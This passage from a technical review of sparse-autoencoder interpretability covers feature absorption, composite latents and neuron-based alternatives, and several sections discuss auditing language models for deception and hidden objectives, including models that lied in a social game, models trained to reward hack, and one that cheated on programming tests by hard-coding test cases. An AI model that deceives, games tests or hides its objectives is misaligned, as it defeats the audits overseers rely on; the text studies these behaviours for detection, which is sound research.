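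Larger dictionaries had more absorption in every design *SAEBench* tested, though the increase was small for the nested Matryoshka design. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues measured absorption in two kinds of SAE at three widths and also found that it grew as SAEs became wider and sparser. But absorption doesn't always increase with width. In the embedding models described earlier, a general latent for words starting with "a" returned in the largest SAE, which allowed more latents to be active at once.

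The score does not distinguish absorption from a full set of conjunctions. *SAEBench* allows up to ten main latents per letter, adding another as long as it raises the group's F1 score by more than 0.03. In the example with 20 contexts, the first ten composite latents all meet that threshold. The other ten contexts would then count as fully absorbed, giving an average score of 0.5, although the dictionary has no general latent. The recall of the best single latent does distinguish the two cases, because it is 5 per cent here and 90 per cent for the general latent with two gaps.

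### Whether the same latents fire in a new context

Auditors often select latents using short, simple examples and then rely on them in longer text. They assume that adding a property to a description adds latents without switching off the ones already active. This holds in a factored dictionary, but in a composite one, "red square" may activate a latent that neither word activates alone.

*Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) tested the assumption. In synthetic data with known features, sufficiently wide SAEs came close to satisfying it. When two features occurred together, the active latents were mostly the ones that each feature activated on its own.

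The result was different in language models. The researchers put 200 nouns into sentences of the form "This is a shovel", then added up to five adjectives, as in "This is a yellow shovel". Typically, between 20 and 60 per cent of the latents originally active on the noun were no longer active, and the share rose as they added adjectives. The results were broadly similar in models ranging from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

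Composite latents could explain part of this loss, because a "yellow shovel" latent might replace the one for "shovel". Bolik and colleagues doubt that absorption is the main cause, since Matryoshka SAEs, which are meant to reduce it, showed similar trends. But those SAEs don't eliminate absorption, so this evidence is only moderately strong.

The model itself may also represent a noun differently after an adjective. In the middle layers, about 60 per cent of the lost latents had been detectable at an earlier layer. Bolik and colleagues examined the encoder's outputs for these latents on the noun, before the activation threshold, and found that about 80 per cent were close to zero and few were strongly negative. The adjective had apparently left little of what those latents detect in the noun's activation, rather than adding something that strongly opposed them.

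The experiment measured which of the noun's latents disappeared, but not whether the phrase activated all the latents of both the noun and the adjectives. It also counted latents that had barely fired the same as those that had fired strongly. Even so, if an auditor chose latents using "This is a shovel", a large share of them could fail to fire in an ordinary sentence.

### Finding a latent and finding none

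In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) describe a failed label search. They had 38 models play a game in which lying about a secret role was the best way to win, and every model lied at least once. They then checked Google's public SAEs for latents with labels such as "deception and betrayal", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts". Most did not fire on the lies, and the only one that fired reliably had a label about secrecy in interactions.

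Several of these labels combine deception with a context, as the labels of composite latents would. But the latents might detect writing about deception rather than lying itself, or the labels might be wrong. DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary, and some of the models played only a few games. The researchers did not train a probe on the lies in the game, so their results don't show whether the activations contained a usable signal that the search missed.

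They also compared average activations in a second setting, where a model either made an insider trade or refused to. The latents separated the two kinds of response without labels. The most informative ones included latents for quantity fields in structured data and for securities regulation. These may reflect the trade orders in one group of responses, in which case they would be poor detectors of dishonesty elsewhere.

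A latent that fires on a concept, and still does so on new text, is good evidence that the model represents the concept, but not that the model acts on it. Even an honest model needs to represent deception to follow a crime novel. Failing to find a latent is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the concept. The concept may be spread over composite latents, its latent may have a misleading label, or the dictionary may have no latent for it, as with many of the London boroughs that Claude 3 Sonnet could name.

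### Searching models for a hidden objective

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams of auditors to find it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training scores a model's answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams succeeded. The fourth could only query the model and had neither SAEs nor access to the training data, so its failure does not show how much SAE search helped the other teams.

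Anthropic's follow-up, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, describes AI agents that investigated the same model by chatting with it, searching its training data and using interpretability tools. Anthropic found that the interpretability tools and the data search were key to success. In one run, an agent used interpretability to hypothesise that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by testing the model's behaviour. The agent needed only a lead from the tool, and a latent with low recall can provide one if it happens to fire.

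The agents identified the objective in only 13 per cent of individual runs, and in 42 per cent when Anthropic combined findings from many agents. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that the search never gives a false alarm, so any discovery settles the question. If the search finds a real objective 13 per cent of the time, finding nothing lowers the auditor's estimate only to 47 per cent. At a 42 per cent success rate, the estimate falls to 37 per cent. The search would need a 95 per cent success rate to lower it to about 5 per cent.

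The dictionary may not have caused these failures. Anthropic says individual agents tended to fixate on early hypotheses, and it had used the same model to develop and test them.

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and tested tools separately by giving an agent chat access plus one extra tool at a time. The SAE tool, which showed the agent the most active latents on 50 general prompts, gave little benefit overall. It did help with a model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, where the agent identified the behaviour in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1 of 16 with chat alone. The agent had picked up the topic from latents about regulation and criticism of government. Two tools that generated varied prompts for the model did better, with 15 of 16.

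In another case, agents did not use a lead from the SAE. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the given test cases. Latents for the format of competitive programming problems were active, but agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code, a failure that better latents would not have fixed.

### Searching for something unknown

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that critics have mostly tested SAEs on the wrong kind of task, which is detecting or steering a concept the researcher has already specified. Probes, prompts and fine-tuning work well for that. SAEs are more useful when the researcher doesn't know which concept matters. For example, a researcher might ask which properties of a headline predict how many people click on it. An SAE supplies a list of candidate properties, which a probe would need before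 it could help answer the question.

Composite latents do less harm when a person uses latents only to get ideas for concepts to study. A latent that covers only one of a concept's 20 contexts can still suggest the concept, and the person can then collect examples from other contexts and train a probe.

Composite latents can still mislead a search. If a "red square" latent predicts clicks, the cause might be the colour, the shape or the pairing, and the researcher has to test these separately. Splitting a concept also makes weak effects harder to detect. If a concept's 1,000 occurrences are divided evenly among 20 latents, each latent's estimate rests on 50 occurrences and has a standard error about 4.5 times as large as an estimate based on all 1,000. A real effect of the whole concept might therefore not be visible in any of the 20. Even a long list of discoveries does not show that the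 search has found everything.

### Comparing a model with a reference panel

In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) narrow the search by first removing what a model shares with others. They train one shared dictionary, the atlas, on four models. For a new model, they keep the atlas's latents and learn only a new set of decoder directions that best rebuild the new model's activations. They then train a separate SAE on what the atlas could not rebuild.

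Wu and Che tested the method by planting three objectives in each of two models, Mistral and Qwen, including one to promote an invented dessert brand. They ranked each latent by how much more active it was on texts that showed the objective than on matched controls. In the SAE trained on the remainder, a latent for the planted objective came first in every run. They tried the alternatives only in Mistral, where the best such latent ranked 12th in an ordinary SAE and 9th in a crosscoder, a dictionary trained on two models jointly. Wu and Che think latents for the planted objectives rank higher with their method because the atlas already contains the general features of wording and chat format that otherwise compete for the top places.

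Suppressing the six highest-ranked directions together reduced the planted behaviour from all relevant answers to none, though it could also make answers generic. This shows that the directions affect the behaviour, but not that any one of them represents the objective as a single concept. The SAE on the remainder still favours sparsity, so it could form composites too.

The ranking also relied on prompts that already brought out the objective. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for has no such prompts, and an auditor who had them could have found the objective by reading a dozen latents in the ordinary SAE. The method also misses concepts that all the reference models share, because these go into the atlas. If every reference model had learned the same kind of deception, it would not show up in the remainder.

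### Checks an auditor can run

An auditor who knows the concept in advance can collect labelled examples from many contexts and compare a linear probe with the best single latent and with a group of latents.

| Probe | Best single latent | Group of latents | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Works | The dictionary has a latent for the concept |
| Works | Misses certain contexts | Works | Absorption |
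| Works | Very low recall | Works | Several composite or narrower latents share the concept |
| Works | Fails | Fails | The SAE does not capture the concept well |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | The layer has no simple direction for it, or the examples are poor |

Researchers should test the probe on contexts absent from its training data. If it learns from 15 contexts and works on the other five, it has probably found something general, but if it fails, it may have learned 15 separate combinations. Even a successful probe shows only that the activation contains the information, not that the model uses it.

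A probe for a rare concept also needs a very low rate of false alarms to score well. If the concept occurs 1,000 times in a million tokens, a probe that finds every occurrence but also fires on 1 per cent of the other tokens gives about 10,000 false alarms and has an F1 score of 0.17.

Grouping latents can also increase false positives. If 20 latents each fire wrongly on 0.1 per cent of tokens, and their errors are independent, the group fires wrongly on about 2 per cent. Extra latents may also reflect accidental patterns in the training examples. Kantamneni and colleagues trained a probe to detect the phrase "living room" and tested it on text in another language. It did slightly better with only the most relevant latent than with eight. The auditor should therefore choose the group on one set of examples, test it on another, and report recall separately for each context.

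When the concept is unknown, the auditor can estimate how often the search works by running it on models with planted behaviours, without telling the searchers what was planted. Sheshadri and colleagues ran their agent 16 times for each model and tool, which gives a success rate for judging a search that finds nothing. To test for the failure described here, the researchers would have to plant the same behaviour once in a single context and once across 20 contexts, then compare how often the search succeeds.

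The resulting rate may overstate success in real audits. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of its representations, so planted behaviours may be easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training. Success also depended heavily on how they planted the behaviour. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51 per cent of runs on the easiest group of models and 22 per cent on the hardest.

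## Ways to reduce the distortion and what they cost

A researcher can work around a composite dictionary by fitting a steering vector to the desired effect, or by checking an audit with a probe. The remedies in this section are meant to remove the mixing itself. Some change SAE training to discourage composite latents. Others analyze the model's weights or neurons instead of using dictionaries of activations.

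### Penalising latents that others can rebuild

A meta-SAE normally examines a finished dictionary. Levinson instead trained one alongside the main SAE and used it to discourage composite latents. The main SAE trains for ten steps while the meta-SAE stays fixed. Then the meta-SAE trains for five steps, learning to rebuild the main SAE's current decoder directions. The main SAE's loss includes a penalty, averaged over its latents:

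p = exp(−‖d − d̂‖² / σ²)

Here d is a latent's decoder direction, d̂ is the meta-SAE's reconstruction of it, and σ² sets how fast the penalty falls as the reconstruction gets worse. The penalty is 1 for a latent that the meta-SAE reconstructs perfectly. With unit-length directions and σ² = 1, the setting Levinson chose, the penalty is still 0.37 for a latent that the meta-SAE cannot reconstruct at all.

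This works only if the meta-SAE is too small to copy the dictionary. Levinson's meta-SAE had 1,800 meta-latents for 20,480 latents. At that ratio, a dictionary with one latent for each of the 900 pairings of 30 colours and 30 shapes would have a meta-SAE with about 80 meta-latents. The meta-SAE could learn all 60 colours and shapes and rebuild every latent from one colour and one shape, so every latent would incur the full penalty. If the 900 latents had unrelated, perpendicular directions, the meta-SAE could copy at most 80 of them.

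The table compares the result in GPT-2 large with that of an ordinary SAE trained on the same data. Extra prediction loss is how much worse the model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation.

| Measure | Ordinary SAE | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average interpretability score (−1 to 1) | 0.230 | 0.248 |
| Extra prediction loss | 2.5% | 3.1% |
| Reconstruction error | – | 9.3% higher |
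| Average correlation between latents' firing | – | 7.5% lower |

The gain in interpretability is real but small, and only 51.6 per cent of latents scored higher than their closest match in the ordinary SAE. A milder penalty lowered the correlation by 3.5 per cent and raised the error by only 1.8 per cent. In Gemma 2 9B, Levinson's preferred setting again raised interpretability by 8.6 per cent, but the results for correlation were mixed and the SAEs had not finished training.

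The correlation measure is a poor test for composite latents. It averages the absolute correlation between the on–off patterns of every pair of latents. With three colours and three shapes in nine equally common combinations, "red" and "blue" never fire together and have a correlation of −0.5, while "red" and "square" are independent. The average is 0.2 for the factored dictionary and 0.125 for the composite one, so the composite dictionary looks better. With a hundred colours and a hundred shapes, the composite dictionary's average is about 50 times lower than the factored one's.

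Levinson's examples also involve words with several senses, such as "cookies" for baking and for web tracking. Separating these senses repairs a polysemantic latent but doesn't show that the penalty can separate red from square. A more direct check, which Levinson does not report, would be to train a new meta-SAE on the finished dictionary and see whether it reconstructs that dictionary less fully than a meta-SAE reconstructs the ordinary one.

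### Dictionaries that must work at several sizes

A Matryoshka SAE arranges its latents in order and has to reconstruct the activation several times, using only the first few latents, then a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the whole dictionary. The groups might contain 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents. Leaving out the sparsity terms, the loss is the sum of the errors:

loss = Σ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

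where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents.

This penalizes absorption. Suppose the "starts with S" latent is in the first group and the "short" latent is in a later one. In an ordinary SAE, the "starts with S" latent can stay inactive on "short" because the "short" latent supplies the same information. In a Matryoshka SAE, the first group has to reconstruct the input without the "short" latent, so its reconstruction gets worse if the "starts with S" latent stays inactive.

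The same pressure can discourage pairings. A first group of six latents can reconstruct all nine coloured shapes exactly if it has one latent for each of the three colours and three shapes, but it has too few latents for nine composites. With those six in place, an active "red square" latent from a later group would add the colour and the shape a second time. The example depends on the first group being exactly the right size, and nobody knows the right size for a language model. In the meta-SAE comparison, Matryoshka dictionaries were less composite than ordinary ones, but their latents still shared parts.

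*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* adds a step that selects latents by their estimated effect on the language model's predictions. After training a Matryoshka SAE, the method scores each latent in the smallest group by multiplying its activation by how sensitive the model's next-token loss is to a small change along the latent's decoder direction. It keeps the fewest latents that account for 90 per cent of the total score and trains a new SAE around this core. The new SAE reuses only the core's encoder weights, which stay frozen, and all its other parameters start from random values.

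After seven rounds on Gemma 2 2B, 197 latents had survived both of the last two selections. The selection had found directions worth keeping, since a new SAE given a random core of the same size instead almost stopped using it during training.

But a useful latent can still be composite. Suppose the next-token loss on a text about a red square depends only on the colour. The score then counts only how much red a latent contributes. A pure "red" latent and the "red square" latent contribute the same amount, so they get the same score. Any separation has to come from the Matryoshka training.

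Finding the core takes seven full training runs, although later SAEs take no more compute to train when they reuse it. The resulting dictionaries had less absorption than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs, but their automated interpretability scores fell sharply when few latents could be active.

### Why a smaller dictionary is not a simple cure

Composite dictionaries need more latents than factored ones, and absorption tends to get worse as dictionaries grow. Training smaller SAEs may therefore reduce absorption, but Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Feature Hedging* that an SAE with too few latents mixes correlated concepts for a different reason. They call this feature hedging.

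Their simplest experiment uses an SAE with one latent and data with two concepts whose directions are perpendicular. The first concept, which could be "animal", is present in 25 per cent of samples. The second, which could be "dog", is present in a fifth of those samples and in no others, so it appears in 5 per cent of all samples. Ideally the latent would represent only "animal", but its encoder and decoder each contained about a quarter as much of "dog" as of "animal".

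A short calculation that ignores the biases and the sparsity penalty gives almost the same figure. The direction with the lowest average error contains 0.24 times as much "dog" as "animal".

| Sample | Share of samples | Squared error, clean latent | Squared error, mixed latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither concept | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| "Animal" only | 20% | 0 | 0.05 |
| Both | 5% | 1 | 0.55 |
| Average | | 0.050 | 0.038 |

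The mixed latent has a small error on every animal, but its error on dogs is much lower, and its average error is 24 per cent lower.

Increasing the sparsity penalty did not remove the mixing, because the second concept never occurred alone and including it in the encoder therefore didn't make the latent fire more often. When Chanin and colleagues let the second concept occur in 10 per cent of the samples without the first, a strong penalty removed the mixing. When they made the two concepts tend to avoid each other, the latent picked up a negative amount of the second concept, and the penalty again made no difference. Steering with that latent would increase the first concept and suppress the second.

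Absorption happens when both concepts have latents, and the general latent then fails to fire on some inputs that contain its concept. Hedging happens when one of the concepts has no latent, and it mixes the missing concept into both the general latent's encoder and its decoder. In the example, steering towards "animal" by 1 would also add 0.24 of "dog".

To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it. They gave an unextended copy the same extra training. If the old latents had included parts of concepts the SAE was missing, those parts should shrink once the new latents represent the concepts. In a separate trial with one added latent, the new latent represented style sheets linked from web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction represented "rel", the HTML attribute used in such links.

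In Gemma 2 2B, hedging was far more severe in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer than in larger ones. Even the largest SAE tested, with 65,536 latents, had more hedging than expected by chance.

Matryoshka SAEs are vulnerable to hedging because their inner groups work like small SAEs. Chanin and colleagues tried giving the inner groups' errors less weight. Hedging adds some of the specific concept to the general latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts some, so the right weight can make the two effects cancel. In a toy example with one general concept and three specific ones, a weight of 0.25 on the inner group gave nearly perfect latents.

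For an SAE with five groups trained on Gemma 2 2B, reducing the weight by a quarter at each step from the largest group to the smallest was a good compromise. This left the smallest group with about a third of the full weight and improved several scores over both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs. But one set of weights cannot always balance the errors for every concept, and concepts in a language model differ widely in how often they occur together.

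### Scoring dictionaries against known concepts

Tests on language models can't show how many concepts a dictionary has recovered, because nobody has the full list. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated artificial activations from 16,384 known concepts in 768 dimensions. They arranged 10,880 of these in hierarchies, where a child concept can occur only with its parent and children of the same parent never occur together. They also added weaker correlations across the whole set. Each activation contains about 34 concepts.

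The benchmark trains SAEs with 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of concepts, because SAEs for language models are probably also too small to represent every concept. It matches each latent to the concept with the closest direction and measures how well the latent detects that concept.

Matryoshka SAEs did best, with an average F1 score of about 0.88 at their peak, even though they reconstructed the activations poorly. Linear probes trained with labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common concepts. No SAE design recovered the concepts perfectly, and because every concept was built as a single direction, curved concepts or others that are hard for an SAE to represent don't explain the failures.

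Matching Pursuit SAEs, by contrast, had the lowest reconstruction error but were poor detectors. They select latents one at a time, each to fit what the earlier ones left over. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the concepts into fewer dimensions, these SAEs reconstructed the activations even better but matched the concepts less well, because they used accidental overlaps between directions. Someone choosing a remedy by reconstruction error would therefore have picked the wrong design.

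Letting more latents be active restored a general "a" latent in embedding models. On the benchmark, this change raised recall but lowered precision, as with the first-letter latents.

Matryoshka SAEs kept their lead in most variations of the data. The exception was data in which the concepts' strengths varied widely, where ordinary SAEs matched the directions best. The ranking may also be less relevant to latents such as "red square", because the benchmark mainly tests for hedging and absorption. It has four concepts for every latent, so a dictionary has little room to give each pairing its own latent.

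### Splitting the weights

All the designs above learn from activations at one layer, so they can't distinguish a pairing that is common in text from one that the model computes. Weight decomposition, which Bushnaq and colleagues used, works from the model's parameters instead. The idea is to write a weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, only a few of which are needed for any one input.

Suppose a matrix reads the colour and shape of an object. It writes the vector a for red, −a for blue, b for square and −b for circle. We can split the matrix into a colour piece and a shape piece, or into the four pieces in the table. Either set adds up exactly to the original matrix.

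| Piece | What it reads | What it writes per unit | Its output on a red square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | v_red + v_square | (a + b)/2 | a + b |
| Red circle | v_red + v_circle | (a − b)/2 | (a − b)/2 |
| Blue square | v_blue + v_square | (b − a)/2 | (b − a)/2 |
| Blue circle | v_blue + v_circle | −(a + b)/2 | 0 |

The "red square" piece alone gives the correct output, a + b. A method that only minimized the number of pieces needed would make the same mistake as an SAE and choose this split, because this split needs one piece per object instead of two.

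However, the "red circle" and "blue square" pieces still produce outputs on a red square. These outputs cancel, so removing only one piece changes the result. A stricter method can require the output to stay the same when it removes any combination of the supposedly unneeded pieces. This rules out the four pairings and leaves the separate colour and shape pieces.

At least in this example, we can therefore use the weights to answer a question that we can't answer from activations. But a language model's matrices contain many overlapping computations, and finding a clean split among them is much harder than recognising one in a matrix with only two computations.

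### Returning to individual neurons

Neurons are the units inside a model's MLPs, and studying them requires no dictionary. Researchers largely moved away from them because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued, as a working hypothesis, that the field had misread the early evidence. The essay revisits InceptionV1, an image model in which almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. With later improvements in architecture, and no change in model size or training data, 99 to 100 per cent of that layer's neurons became easy to interpret.

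Counting positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata also estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in a language model have one main job. In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) call neurons sparse, predictable and easy to describe concisely.

Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the model's activations, scaled by how active the neuron is. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, therefore looked at these vectors as well as what makes neurons fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the name "John" in two unrelated prompts, one about a password cracker called John the Ripper and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John.

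Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of sampled cases. This is good evidence against the mixing of unrelated concepts, but composite latents often combine related ones. A neuron that added "scientist" and "German" together might not count as mixed by this standard.

A neuron can still respond to a combination such as "red square", but that combination is part of the model rather than a by-product of an SAE's sparsity penalty. An edge to that neuron in a circuit describes a real connection.

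A drawback of using neurons is that one concept or fact may be spread over many of them. Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though those neurons generally represent related concepts. Neurons also don't guarantee clean edits. In Chaudhary and Geiger's test on cities, neurons separated country from continent no better than the best SAE's latents did.

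The number of neurons that matter also grows with model size. Tigges and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token to a few of its many specialised "expert" networks. When they switched off all but the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, the prediction loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) then measured how many neurons 23 open models need to stay within the same limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number of neurons per token rose about twentyfold. A researcher would therefore have more neurons to interpret in a larger model even if each one were perfectly clear.

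### Tests on circuits, steering and audits

Some of the most practical tests have used neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that circuits are as sparse in MLP neurons as in SAE latents, and they built a circuit-tracing method on neurons. Using neurons removes the transcoder and its possible shortcuts, but the resulting graphs can be harder to read.

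*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) compared neurons with transcoder latents on 100 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, Gemma 2 2B has to identify the state and then its capital. A language model read descriptions of the nodes in each graph and grouped related ones into supernodes.

| Nodes in the graph | Average number | Average number grouped | Share grouped |
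|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder latents | 44.6 | 26.8 | 60.2% |
| MLP neurons | 148.1 | 32.1 | 21.6% |

Patel and colleagues suggest that many neurons lack a clean concept. Part of the gap between neurons and transcoder latents may come from the set-up, because the team deliberately kept more neurons so that a similar number would be grouped, and the extra neurons are likely to be less relevant. But some neuron graphs lacked an important step. For example, the neuron graph for a question about Burlington had no group for Vermont, while the transcoder graph did.

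In the transcoder graphs, suppressing the group for the intermediate state or country made the correct answer less likely, so these groups had a causal role. The comparison with neurons did not include that test. If a group is missing, the neurons may not represent Vermont separately, or the language model may have failed to recognise the neurons that do.

The same study shows that a graph can be readable without explaining how the model does the arithmetic. On about 200 addition problems, only 12 of 1,885 supernodes had names that described a step in the arithmetic. Most named digits or other surface features. Yet in a sample of these graphs, the supernodes' descriptions scored 87 per cent on a test of whether they identified the supernodes' members, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

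Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons by what makes them fire and what they write. Steering with these neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods. As detectors of harmful text, the neurons generally beat keyword and similarity searches but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, where researchers could compare each neuron with its counterpart in the original model. These results show that neurons can be useful without a learned dictionary, but not that they cause fewer side effects than composite latents.

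Most of the evidence for improved SAEs comes from *SAEBench*, which includes some interventions. In two of its tests, researchers remove latents linked to one concept and check how classifiers that read the altered activations respond. Matryoshka SAEs did best or nearly best on both. But when Chanin and colleagues adjusted the weights on the groups, moderate weights did better on one test and higher weights did better on the other. The two tests should measure the same thing, and Chanin and colleagues could not fully explain why the results differed.

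The attribution-guided SAEs did better on the *RAVEL* test of edits to single facts. This result is closer to the Tokyo experiment than any other for redesigned SAEs. But it covers a narrow set of facts in one model, and doesn't show whether the improvement came from fewer composite latents.

Levinson did not test the jointly trained SAE on steering, circuits or audits. The radiology study steered with a Matryoshka SAE and found many side effects, but did not compare it with an ordinary SAE.

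To compare the side effects of steering with an ordinary SAE and a redesigned one fairly, researchers would steer with latents for the same concepts from each and adjust the strengths until the intended effects were equal. At equal strength, a latent that barely changed the output would appear to have fewer side effects simply because it had less effect overall.
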